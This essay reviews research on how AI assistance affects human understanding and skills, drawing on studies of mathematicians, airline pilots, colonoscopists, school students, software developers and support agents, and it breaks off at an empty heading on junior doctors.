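Mathematics is the clearest example of reliable checking without understanding. A proof checker is a program that reads a proof in a formal language and checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. If it accepts the proof, the theorem is true, even if the proof is a million lines long and nobody can follow it. People therefore don't need to understand the steps of such a proof to catch errors in it.

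They still have to understand what the machine has proved. Someone who wants a theorem about all whole numbers above 5 might mistype the condition so that it covers only numbers above 5 and below 3. No such numbers exist, so any claim about all of them counts as true, and the checker will accept a valid but worthless proof. An expert may need an hour to read the statement carefully, but could need years to understand the proof. Most other work has no such checker. For example, no program can certify that a letter to a landlord makes the best case for the tenant.

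### Answering for the result

A hospital director answers for operations she could not perform, so accountability does not require understanding every detail. She must still know what the operation was for, why it was reasonable to rely on the surgeon, and who can put things right if it goes wrong. The person responsible for an AI's work needs to know at least as much about that work. Somebody must also be able to supply the details when a patient or a tax inspector asks for them.

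When people did the work themselves, the product gave some assurance that someone understood it. Xing, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Mentorship, Interrupted*, studied Google Summer of Code, a programme in which experienced programmers mentor newcomers to open-source projects. They interviewed 15 mentors and administrators and analysed 15 discussions on the mentors' mailing list. Mentors used to judge newcomers by their code, but code can now pass every test even when the person who submitted it could not have written it and cannot explain or maintain it. One mentor selected an applicant whose proposal looked correct, then found that the applicant did not know how to run basic commands.

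Asking people to explain their work does not always solve the problem. When another mentor asked contributors why they had made a change, they replied with an AI-generated answer. Xing and colleagues still found that rules about understanding were easier to apply than rules about who wrote the code. Mentors found it almost impossible to prove that AI had written something, but they could ask for an explanation and use the conversation to teach.

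These are mentors' accounts, and the researchers interviewed no newcomers. The programme also exists to train future maintainers, so it has more reason to insist on understanding than a company that needs one working program quickly.

### When understanding is the goal

A company that buys payroll software wants correct payslips and is happy to do without an explanation of each one, but many mathematicians want explanations of their results. Collas (2026) recalls in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that the mathematician William Thurston replaced the question of how mathematicians prove theorems with that of how they advance human understanding.

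On 11 September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, applied this view to AI in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). A week earlier, AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems, according to Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (2026). The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they object that AI companies treat famous problems as a benchmark, when solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding.

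Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy for advancing understanding because nobody could do it without new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the solution, until students could read it in a textbook. The medallists fear that AI will produce solutions faster than people can digest them, so that more problems are solved without any gain in understanding. They also say that ideas from AI need mathematicians willing to develop them and pass them on. Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* raises a more mundane concern, that an AI may spend pages of a proof on something obvious and compress the hardest part into a few sentences.

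Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, did not sign the statement, which had more than 7,200 signatures by 16 September. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), he agrees that people learn from working on a problem even if they fail. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and started by looking at the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125. The differences between neighbours are 7, 19, 37 and 61, the differences between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the next differences are 6 and 6. He found that repeated differences of other powers also end in a constant. This didn't help him prove the theorem, but when he later studied such sequences, he understood them much better than he would have otherwise.

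Gowers disagrees that understanding is everybody's main goal. Some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding because it helps them do so, while others mainly want to understand and use problems to do that. He thinks mathematics has benefited from having both, and doesn't want to tell the problem-solvers, including himself, that they have the wrong temperament. On his view, the medallists' argument applies directly to those who mainly want to understand, and only indirectly to the problem-solvers.

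Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) contains further objections. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, which develops AI for mathematics, argues that mathematicians have always relied on theorems they don't fully understand, so formally verified machine proofs simply give them more to build on. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees with the medallists that knowing that a theorem is true is different from knowing why. But he points out that universities had rewarded producing papers for decades before AI became good at it.

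The medallists are persuasive about what many mathematicians value. They say flatly that the companies' push to solve problems as a benchmark is detrimental to mathematics, and they complain that solutions are announced in a rush, without a proper write-up or credit to earlier work. The larger harm they fear is that mass-produced results "could destroy fertile ground" for new ideas. People can still study a machine's proof, but fewer may bother once the problem is solved and the credit has gone elsewhere. It is too early to know whether this will happen.

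Some mathematicians use AI to understand more. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) reports that it has given him a better grasp of ideas that interest him and has helped him prove theorems and proofread exams. He calls it a fantastic tool for someone at his career stage. He still likes to write without it when he can, partly because he thinks doing so is good for his brain.

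## Deskilling: losing an ability one already had

A group of accountants who had used automated accounting software for more than a decade found, once they no longer had it, that they had forgotten how to do several routine parts of their job, according to a 2018 study by the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila and his team. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) describes the study. The accountants had lost the ability to do a kind of work, which is a more general loss than forgetting what one payroll program does, since a person can look that up in the manual.

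Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of practice. To show it, a researcher needs evidence that the person was once better at doing the task unaided, and that they got worse because the machine was doing it. The review *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* defines deskilling in medicine as an erosion of skills "due to the over-reliance on automated systems". "Over-reliance" implies a fault, but the accountants may have been right to rely on software that worked and still have lost the ability.

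### Changes that resemble deskilling

People can also do worse without a machine because they try less hard. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, people solved fewer fraction problems within minutes of losing a chatbot, which is too soon for them to have forgotten how to do fractions. A drop in motivation should disappear once the person has a good reason to try, whereas a lost ability comes back only with practice. Few studies test whether worse performance comes from lower motivation or lost ability.

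Sometimes people give up a skill on purpose. An accountant who decides never to add up a column by hand again will get slower at it, but she has chosen this and knows about it. Deskilling is a problem mainly when people lose an ability that they or others still count on.

"Deskilling" has an older meaning in the study of work. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), the American writer Harry Braverman argued that employers break skilled work into simple tasks and leave the planning to managers because this makes workers cheaper and easier to control. Suppose a factory gives a machinist a new lathe that follows a program written in the office. He is as capable as before, but his job no longer requires his skill, and the factory can replace him with someone who never had it. Braverman's claim is about power and pay, and could be true even if no worker ever forgot anything. People can also forget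 how to do their jobs without an employer being involved, as a self-employed accountant might.

### The argument from disuse

The usual case for expecting automation to deskill people has three premises:

1. Skills fade without practice.
2. Automation takes away practice.
3. People still need the skills.

If all three premises are true of the same skill, automation will leave people unable to do something they need to do. Bainbridge's plant operators, who had to take over from a computer after years of watching a screen, were in this position. But each premise is true of only some skills.

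Some skills fade much faster than others. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) taught people to fly on instruments until they were proficient, then tested them again after four months without flying. The trainees could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of which steps they had completed, and doing calculations in their heads. American flying rules reflect this difference, according to Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. A pilot can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in good visibility, but loses the right to fly on instruments after six months.

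The second premise fails when the machine leaves people enough to do. Many airlines let pilots switch off the autopilot for practice, and expect them to check the computer's calculations when the autopilot is on. A doctor whose software marks suspicious spots on a screen still has to look at it. The software might even teach the doctor what to look for.

Some skills stop mattering once machines do the task reliably. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, Tanner (2026) reports that the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalled worrying that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen to fix something that went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, "they don't need to open the belly", because surgeons can deal with many complications without doing so.

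This is one surgeon's recollection, and "many" leaves some complications for which a patient still needs somebody who can operate the old way. Machines can also become unavailable without warning. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist, cites cyberattacks and compromised IT systems as examples in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025). Whether a skill has become unnecessary therefore depends on how often people have to work without the machine, and on what happens when they do that work badly.

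### Airline pilots without their automation

Casner and colleagues tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator at NASA. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, about three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the route and guides the aircraft along it. A second pilot sat beside each pilot and did routine tasks on request, but was told not to point out problems or suggest solutions.

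The researchers took away the autopilot, then also the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. Only 2 of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with all of these aids off, but the pilots still flew well. On the way to the airport, they missed 10% of their assigned altitudes by more than 300 feet when flying by hand, compared with 2% on autopilot, a difference that could be due to chance. They did worse during the busy few minutes of abandoning a landing and climbing away, missing 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the two hand-flown conditions.

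The pilots had much more trouble with the mental work that the computer usually does. The researchers asked them to navigate by radio beacon, which all of them had learned in training and none of them still practised. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the equipment correctly, so they still remembered how to use it. But only one pilot made no significant errors. Four read out an instruction to descend and then failed to follow it, three went below the minimum safe altitude on the approach, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing.

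The researchers also made instruments fail and secretly disabled the warnings. When one altimeter began to lag, every pilot remarked on it, but five did not look at the other altimeters in the cockpit, which were correct. Twelve followed the faulty one until they were more than 300 feet off. When the airspeed sensors failed, no reliable reading was available, and 15 of the 16 pilots slowed until an alarm warned them that the aircraft was about to stall. Half of them set off the alarm at least four times before they dealt with the problem.

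These results match the pattern Mengelkoch and colleagues found after four months without flying. They only partly support Bainbridge, who expected manual control to suffer when operators stopped using it. Casner and colleagues saw some rustiness and thought the pilots should practise more by hand.

But nobody had given these pilots the same tests before their cockpits were automated, so the study can't show whether they had lost any skill, or how much. Some may never have been good at diagnosing a faulty altimeter. Pilots who said they sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings at their airline did no better than the rest, which suggests that lack of practice isn't the whole explanation. The researchers suggest that the airlines' training covers only a few familiar failures.

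Casner and colleagues propose that pilots keep their skills if they mentally follow what the automation is doing. They interrupted 16 pilots about every two minutes to ask what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Years of inattention may have eroded these pilots' skills, or they may just have been inattentive that day. With so few pilots, either correlation could be far from the true value.

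The argument that pilots lose important skills through disuse is strongest for diagnosing instrument failures. This skill seems both easy to lose and necessary, since a pilot may have to use it when the warning system has failed too. Hand-flying matters in an emergency but seems to hold up fairly well without practice. The ability to navigate by beacon is easy to lose, but a pilot with a working computer seldom needs it.

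### A fall in detection at four Polish clinics

The best-known evidence that AI deskills professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes any they find. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the percentage of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to get bowel cancer later.

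Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four clinics in Poland that began using AI in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies. As part of a separate trial, the AI switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. They left out each clinic's first 100 colonoscopies after the AI arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it.

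The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had practised for almost 28 years on average. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change. The doctors found six cancers before and eight after.

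The patients may have changed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. On 1 January 2022, partway through the study, Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme, and the clinics gave the free places to people on their waiting lists. The reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients, which makes it harder to rule out an effect from this change. A heavier workload is a weaker explanation. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI, and Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre that this could have tired the doctors. But the figures leave out the screening examinations that had stopped, so the doctors may have been no busier.

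On days with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% before they had AI, although the difference was not significant after adjustment. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points. These results suggest that something besides the doctors' skill had changed. Either the AI helped them much less than usual, and not enough to make up for the skill they had lost, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

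Most of the fall also came from the five women among the 19 doctors. Their rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. If the women's rate had stayed the same, the overall fall would have been about 2 points instead of 6. There is no obvious reason why AI should affect women more, so the cause may lie with particular doctors or clinics. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could greatly affect how much they found.

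Even if AI caused the fall, lack of practice is an unlikely reason. The doctors did an average of 42 of these examinations each without AI in the first period and 34 in the second. Someone with 28 years' experience does not forget how to recognise an adenoma because of a drop that small. They more plausibly picked up a habit. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when they had AI. A doctor who gets used to waiting for the software to mark something might keep waiting when it is off. Osmani likewise asks whether the doctors lost skill or changed their habits. A habit can harm patients as much as lost skill can, but a reminder might be enough to correct it.

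In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable explanation, which they call skill reallocation. If software reliably looks for growths, doctors may pay less attention to looking for them and more to exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. The study did not measure those tasks, so this is only a possibility. In their reply, Budzyń and two of his co-authors describe their work as "hypothesis-generating" and call for trials to test whether the effect is real.

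### No lasting change at three Norwegian clinics

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three clinics in Norway between 2021 and 2025. (Mori also worked on the Polish study.) Each doctor first worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, and aimed to do at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. Six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The researchers measured the percentage of the 5,013 examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp, or growth, of 5 millimetres or more.

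| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but made no detectable difference to the experienced ones. Neither group did significantly better or worse after losing access to the AI than before getting it.

The less experienced doctors appear to have kept more than half of their improvement only because of who did the later examinations. Three of the seven did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase, and two of those three had some of the lowest rates to begin with. The apparent gain disappeared when the researchers accounted for which doctor did each examination. On a simple average, the seven doctors' own rates fell by just under 2 points.

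### Why the two studies differ

The Polish study tested doctors who were still using AI on other days of the same week or month, while the Norwegian study tested doctors who had stopped. Among the experienced Norwegian doctors, the average examination in the last phase took place about four months after the average one with AI. If AI gives doctors a bad habit that wears off in a few weeks, it would show up in the Polish study but mostly not in the Norwegian one. For this reason, Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary.

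Length of exposure doesn't explain the difference so easily. The Norwegian doctors each did an average of 134 examinations with AI. The Polish study included 734 with AI, or about 39 per doctor, though the doctors will have done others that it left out. If using AI gradually wore away an ability, the Norwegians should have lost more. But the experienced Norwegians gained nothing from the AI even while using it. Some of the doctors in the Norwegian study found its sound signal disturbing, and the experienced ones may have paid the AI too little attention to become dependent on it.

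The studies also counted different growths. The Polish figure includes adenomas of any size, but not the flat growths called sessile serrated lesions. The Norwegian figure includes both kinds, but only if the doctor judged them to be at least 5 millimetres across. AI mostly helps doctors find small adenomas. In an Italian-led trial that Sánchez describes, it raised the detection rate for adenomas of 5 millimetres or less from 26.5% to 33.7%. If doctors who are used to AI mainly overlook the smallest growths, the Norwegian measure would hardly change. That would fit the Polish finding that advanced adenomas were as common as before, and it would also make the loss less serious for patients.

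The mix of patients could have affected either result. In Norway, the less experienced doctors saw older patients in the last phase than in the first (a median age of 61, compared with 56) and fewer with inflammatory bowel disease (15%, compared with 26%). Both changes make a doctor more likely to find polyps, so they could hide a loss of skill. The experienced doctors' patients changed less. The Polish study excluded people with inflammatory bowel disease, but the upheaval in screening could have changed its mix of patients in other ways.

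Finally, a study can be too small to detect an effect. The Norwegian researchers designed theirs to detect a 5-point rise while AI was in use. If we ignore differences between doctors, their experienced group gave them roughly a 90% chance of detecting a later 6-point fall, but only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a 3-point fall. The confidence interval for that group runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2.

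The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to, because both are compatible with a true fall of 2 to 5 points among experienced doctors. Even if AI had the same effect in both countries, two studies of this size would differ by at least this much about 7% of the time.

### A third study, from Japan

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) has a design closer to that of the Polish study and covers a longer period. A Japanese hospital put AI in half of its examination rooms for three years, so doctors kept switching between working with and without it. Adenoma detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved, and the others stayed about the same.

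This result counts against the idea that alternating with AI always harms doctors' unassisted performance. But over three years, doctors could have improved for other reasons, and that improvement could hide a loss of skill. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the result reassuring, but notes that it comes from one hospital and that the research team included developers of the AI.

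A letter in the same journal, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that in the Japanese data, doctors found large adenomas more often in the rooms without AI, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. The patients may also have differed, since they were not randomly assigned and an invasive cancer is usually harder to overlook than a tiny polyp. Either way, this concerns performance with AI, and the software could distract doctors who have not lost any skill.

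### What the colonoscopy studies leave open

Neither the Polish nor the Norwegian study had a comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed over the same period could have caused a fall or hidden one. This is a particular problem for the less experienced Norwegians, because doctors at that stage would normally be improving. Their average examination in the last phase came 17 months after their average one in the first. If they got no better in that time, AI may have kept them from improving, or they may already have stopped improving.

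The studies also can't rule out a slower loss. No doctor in either study went years without examining patients unaided, whereas the accountants had gone years without doing their routine tasks. Both samples are also small, because the question is how doctors change, and the studies included only 19 and 13 doctors despite having thousands of patients. A much better study would randomly assign several dozen doctors to work with or without AI for a few years and regularly test all of them without it. Repeating the test after a few weeks of practice would also show whether any loss was hard to reverse.

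Scientific American reports that in a survey of American health workers published in June 2026, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses were worried about losing their skills through over-reliance on AI. This isn't evidence that they have lost any skills. They could be worried because they have noticed themselves getting worse, or because they have read about the Polish study.

### How much a lost ability matters

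A hospital might reasonably accept some deskilling. Suppose a doctor finds adenomas in 28% of patients before using AI. With AI she finds them in 34%, but after a year of using it she finds them in only 22% when it is off. If the AI is available for 99 of every 100 patients, she will find adenomas in almost 34% of patients overall, which is clearly better than before. If it is available for half of them, she will find adenomas in 28%, the same as before. Patients would be better served by a doctor who had never used AI only if it were off more than half the time.

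The balance is different in an airliner, where the automation may shut off because something else has failed, and one bad flight can kill everyone on board. Scheduled practice may be worth it to maintain a pilot's ability to diagnose a blocked airspeed sensor, even if most pilots never use that ability and its loss would look negligible when averaged over thousands of uneventful flights.

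## Never-skilling: failing to acquire an ability in the first place

The Polish colonoscopists had practised for decades before AI arrived, so researchers could compare their work before and after. Nobody can do that for a trainee who has had AI since her first colonoscopy. If she finds few growths when the software is off, AI may have kept her from learning, or she may just be inexperienced.

Never-skilling is the failure to acquire an ability because a machine did the work through which a person would have learned it. The commentary *AI In Dental Education* applies the term only to students who advance without the knowledge and independent reasoning a clinician should have, because AI has repeatedly done that thinking for them. Writing poor prompts or distrusting AI does not count as never-skilling.

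An exam taken without AI can show that someone lacks an ability, but not why. To show never-skilling, a researcher has to compare trainees who had AI with similar trainees who did not. Older doctors are a poor comparison group because they have had more practice. Trainees at hospitals without AI would be better, but there will be fewer of them as AI spreads.

The trainee may not notice either. The accountants who lost their software could remember doing the work themselves, but someone who never learned a task has no earlier ability to notice losing. According to OnlineMedEd's *Deskilling, Never-Skilling, Mis-Skilling*, a 2026 paper in Nature Medicine calls this "false proficiency", competence that looks real until the AI is gone.

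### Why smooth practice can teach less

Suppose a student has to solve 3x + 5 = 20. To do it himself, he must remember what to do with the 5 and the 3, and recalling a method makes it easier to recall next time. If he divides 20 by 3 before dealing with the 5, he gets x = 1.67. When he puts that back into the equation, the left side comes to 10 instead of 20, so he knows he has gone wrong and can work out why. A student who reads "x = 5" on a screen gets the right answer without practising any of this.

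Psychologists use the term "desirable difficulties" for obstacles that slow people down during practice but improve what they can do later. Sullivan (2026), in *The real test of an AI tutor is what learners do without it*, recommends building them into AI tutors for doctors. Some difficulties don't help people learn. For example, a beginner who doesn't know that he may subtract 5 from both sides of an equation can stare at it for an hour and learn nothing.

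AI-written hints can help people learn. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024) describes an experiment that randomly assigned 274 people to work on mathematics problems with hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints. It did not learn significantly more than the group with human hints, so the experiment doesn't show that ChatGPT was the better tutor.

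If learning depends on effort that assistance can remove, a student's practice scores may rise while the student learns less. A teacher who sees only the finished exercises would then wrongly conclude that the student is learning more.

### School students with two kinds of chatbot

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested this on nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students practised it and then took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades.

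The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. One group had only the textbook and their notes. Another also had a plain chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4. The third had a guided tutor, which used the same model but had instructions to give hints without revealing the answer. The tutor also had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes.

The working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports results as a share of full marks, adjusted for students' earlier grades and other differences.

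| Group | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes only | 28% | 32% |
| Plain chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Guided tutor | 65% | 32% |

Students with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than students who had no AI, but 17% lower in the exam. That 17% relative fall equals about 5 percentage points of the full marks, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 10 points. Students with the guided tutor scored 127% higher in practice than students who had no AI, but their exam scores were not detectably different.

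Students who used the plain chatbot did not realise they had learned less, and those who used the guided tutor wrongly thought they had done significantly better in the exam. The chatbots also narrowed the gap between strong and weak students during practice, but the gap returned in the exam, so a school that looked only at practice work might have thought its weakest students were catching up.

The plain chatbot could have harmed learning by giving wrong answers or by letting students skip the work. When the researchers asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each problem, it was right only 51% of the time. On practice problems it always got right, students who used it scored an estimated 36 points higher than students without AI, but on problems where its reasoning was always wrong, they scored about 9 points lower. This pattern suggests that many of them copied its answers.

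However, the chatbot's error rate on a practice problem made no detectable difference to how students did on the matching exam problem. Bastani and colleagues therefore think students lost more by using the chatbot as a "crutch" than by believing its mistakes. This is probably right, but the evidence is weaker than for the harm itself. For problems the chatbot always got right, the estimated loss in the exam was 3.5 points, which could be due to chance.

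This matters because current models get nearly all such problems right. A better chatbot would mislead fewer students but give them less reason to check its answers. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no reliable difference between studies that used ChatGPT-3.5 and studies that used ChatGPT-4. Both are much weaker than today's models, so it remains unclear which effect is larger.

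The experiment covered one subject at one school in the autumn of 2023, when chatbots were still a novelty. Students took the exam straight after the practice, so the results show that they learned less in those sessions, but they could still have caught up later.

### Developers learning an unfamiliar library

Adults learning on the job are under more pressure to finish than to learn. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior software developers to build two features with Trio, a package of ready-made code that lets a program do other work while it waits for something, such as a download. Trio was new to the developers. The researchers gave a randomly chosen group an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. They told all the developers that a quiz would follow, but urged them to work as fast as they could.

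The developers with AI scored an average of 50% on the quiz, and the others averaged 67%. Anthropic summarizes this as "17% lower", but the gap is 17 percentage points, so the AI group's score was about a quarter lower. The AI group finished in about 23 minutes and the others in about 25, a difference that could be due to chance. Some developers in the AI group spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

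The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. Developers without AI had made more errors during the task, including errors about how Trio works, and had to fix them alone. Shen and Tamkin suspect that making and fixing these errors taught the developers to find faults.

From screen recordings, the researchers also sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| Use of the assistant | People | Time | Quiz score |
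|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix faults | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 developers who used AI at least partly to understand the code averaged about 69%, about the same as those who had no AI. The 12 who mainly handed their problems to it averaged about 33%. The two developers with the highest scores let the assistant write the code, just like those who delegated everything, but then spent a few more minutes asking about it.

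These groups are tiny, and the developers chose how to work. Someone who already understands the general ideas can ask better questions, and the four who needed 31 minutes may have been struggling from the start. The table suggests ways of using AI that are compatible with learning, but it can't show that a developer who switched methods would learn more.

Engineer's Codex, a newsletter for programmers, also objects that the quiz had no questions on writing code, so it tested what the group without AI had practised more. That is true, but Shen and Tamkin chose the questions because people who supervise AI's code need to read it and find its faults. The newsletter also argues that what someone absorbs from a 35-minute tutorial is not really skill formation. This is a better objection, because a developer who needs Trio at work will use it many times and may learn later what she missed the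 first time.

### Asking for help and thinking alone

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, examined whether it matters more how often learners ask for help or how much they think for themselves. Their 124 participants solved puzzles in which five clues determined the order of six objects. They worked alone, then for 20 minutes under one of three conditions, then alone again. During those 20 minutes, some had no help, while others could ask for the correct position of one object. They lost either 0.1 or 0.18 of a point per request and earned one point per solved puzzle. The "AI" was simulated and always right.

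Every group improved on average, but people with cheap help improved least. Their rate of correct placements rose by 1.32 objects per minute, compared with 1.66 for people with expensive help and 1.95 for people with none. The difference between the cheap-help and no-help groups is statistically significant only under a lenient test. By the end, people who had had cheap help were as accurate as the others but slower, taking 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who had had no help.

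The researchers then measured how much of each puzzle a person had worked on before asking for help. People who spent a larger share of the time working alone improved more, while the number of requests did not predict improvement once the researchers accounted for initial ability. So someone who thinks for three minutes and then asks for two positions may learn more than someone who asks for one position at the start. An extra minute of working alone, out of the 20, was associated with about 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers afterwards.

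This agrees with the differences among Shen and Tamkin's developers, but the evidence is weak. The estimated effect of working alone was barely distinguishable from zero. Of the 82 people who could get help, 33 never asked, so the finding depends on the other 49. The researchers set the price of help but not how long people thought before asking, and people who enjoy puzzles might both wait longer and learn faster.

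### Ten thousand programmers over eight years

All these experiments lasted from about an hour to a few lessons. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users from 2018 to 2025 on Codeforces, a website where programmers practise problems and compete. Each user has a rating that goes up when they do better than expected in contests.

Codeforces doesn't record who uses AI, so Yao looked for signs of AI use in the submissions. People who paste in a chatbot's solution are more likely to be right the first time than people who solve a problem alone, who often submit a faulty program, change a line and try again a minute later. Yao combined three measures into an "AI-prompt signature": more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per solved problem, and fewer quick retries.

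A programmer can leave the same traces without AI by testing code carefully before submitting it, practising on problems that are too easy, or getting better. These traces became more common among people who joined in the years when GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT came out, but the increase doesn't closely match the timing of either release.

After ChatGPT's release, ordinary users whose signature was one standard deviation stronger gained about 18 fewer rating points, a difference of roughly 6% of the average gain. Among users who had also qualified for elite contests that ban AI, the link was weaker and could be due to chance. In one of those contests, a team competition for university students, members who had shifted further towards the signature beforehand tended to be in higher-scoring teams, but only if they had started in the AI era. That result was borderline statistically significant.

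Yao interprets the results to mean that some learners delegate their practice to AI while others practise with its help. Both kinds use Codeforces, but qualifying rounds without AI keep those who have only delegated out of the elite group. A simpler explanation for the elite programmers' results is that people get more problems right at the first attempt as they improve. But this doesn't easily explain why the gap between ordinary and elite users was close to zero among people who joined before AI tools existed, and grew with each later group. The study therefore supports the experiments, but could not establish the effect by itself.

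### Support agents who kept their gains

The best-known evidence on the other side is a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond of 5,172 customer-support agents at one firm. An AI suggested replies to the agents while they chatted with customers. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) reports that they resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and that newer and less skilled agents gained most.

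When the AI stopped working, agents who had used it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it, so they had not just been relying on its suggestions. The less experienced agents had also begun to communicate more like the firm's best agents.

Outages are a good way to measure unassisted performance because nobody at the firm had to agree to work without AI. They are less convincing than an experiment that removes AI at random. New agents also get faster with experience, which is hard to separate from what the AI taught them, and chat speed is a narrower measure than a mathematics exam. Still, if AI had prevented these agents from learning their job, they should have struggled when it failed.

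### When help teaches

Tsipursky suggests that the agents learned because they had to do something with the AI's advice. An agent who edits a suggested reply sees how the customer reacts and soon handles a similar complaint from another customer, whereas a student who copies a solution skips the exercise. Tsipursky points out that neither study tested this explanation.

The two kinds of work also differ in what a learner can take from a finished answer. A sentence that calms one angry customer will probably calm the next, so a support agent who memorises it has learned part of the job. The answer to one combinatorics problem does not solve the next one, so the student needs to learn the method that produced it.

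What learners gain from AI also depends on what help they would have had without it. The students in Turkey had just had a lesson and could consult a textbook, and the guided tutor taught them no more than those did. Pardos and Bhandari found that hints were beneficial when the alternative was no help at all. Support agents may have had few chances to see how their best colleagues dealt with customers, in which case the AI gave them examples they would otherwise have missed.

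Training with a chess computer leaves the learner's own practice intact, because the computer replaces the opponent and the player still has to choose every move. Yao cites a study in which this training raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, mostly among lower-rated players.

The same tool can have opposite effects on people in the same job. In a three-month experiment with patent lawyers, also cited by Yao, junior lawyers who had used AI did no better on average in a later task without it than juniors who had not, but more of them did either well or badly. The researchers think that AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. Only senior lawyers who had used AI did better on average, perhaps because they knew enough to see what was good about its drafts.

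These cases suggest that people learn from assistance when they still try the task themselves and find out whether their attempt worked, or when the assistance shows them good examples they can reuse. It replaces learning when they can hand in the result without doing either. No single experiment has compared all these conditions, and the evidence on early attempts comes mostly from learners who chose for themselves whether to make one.

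### What junior doctors may miss

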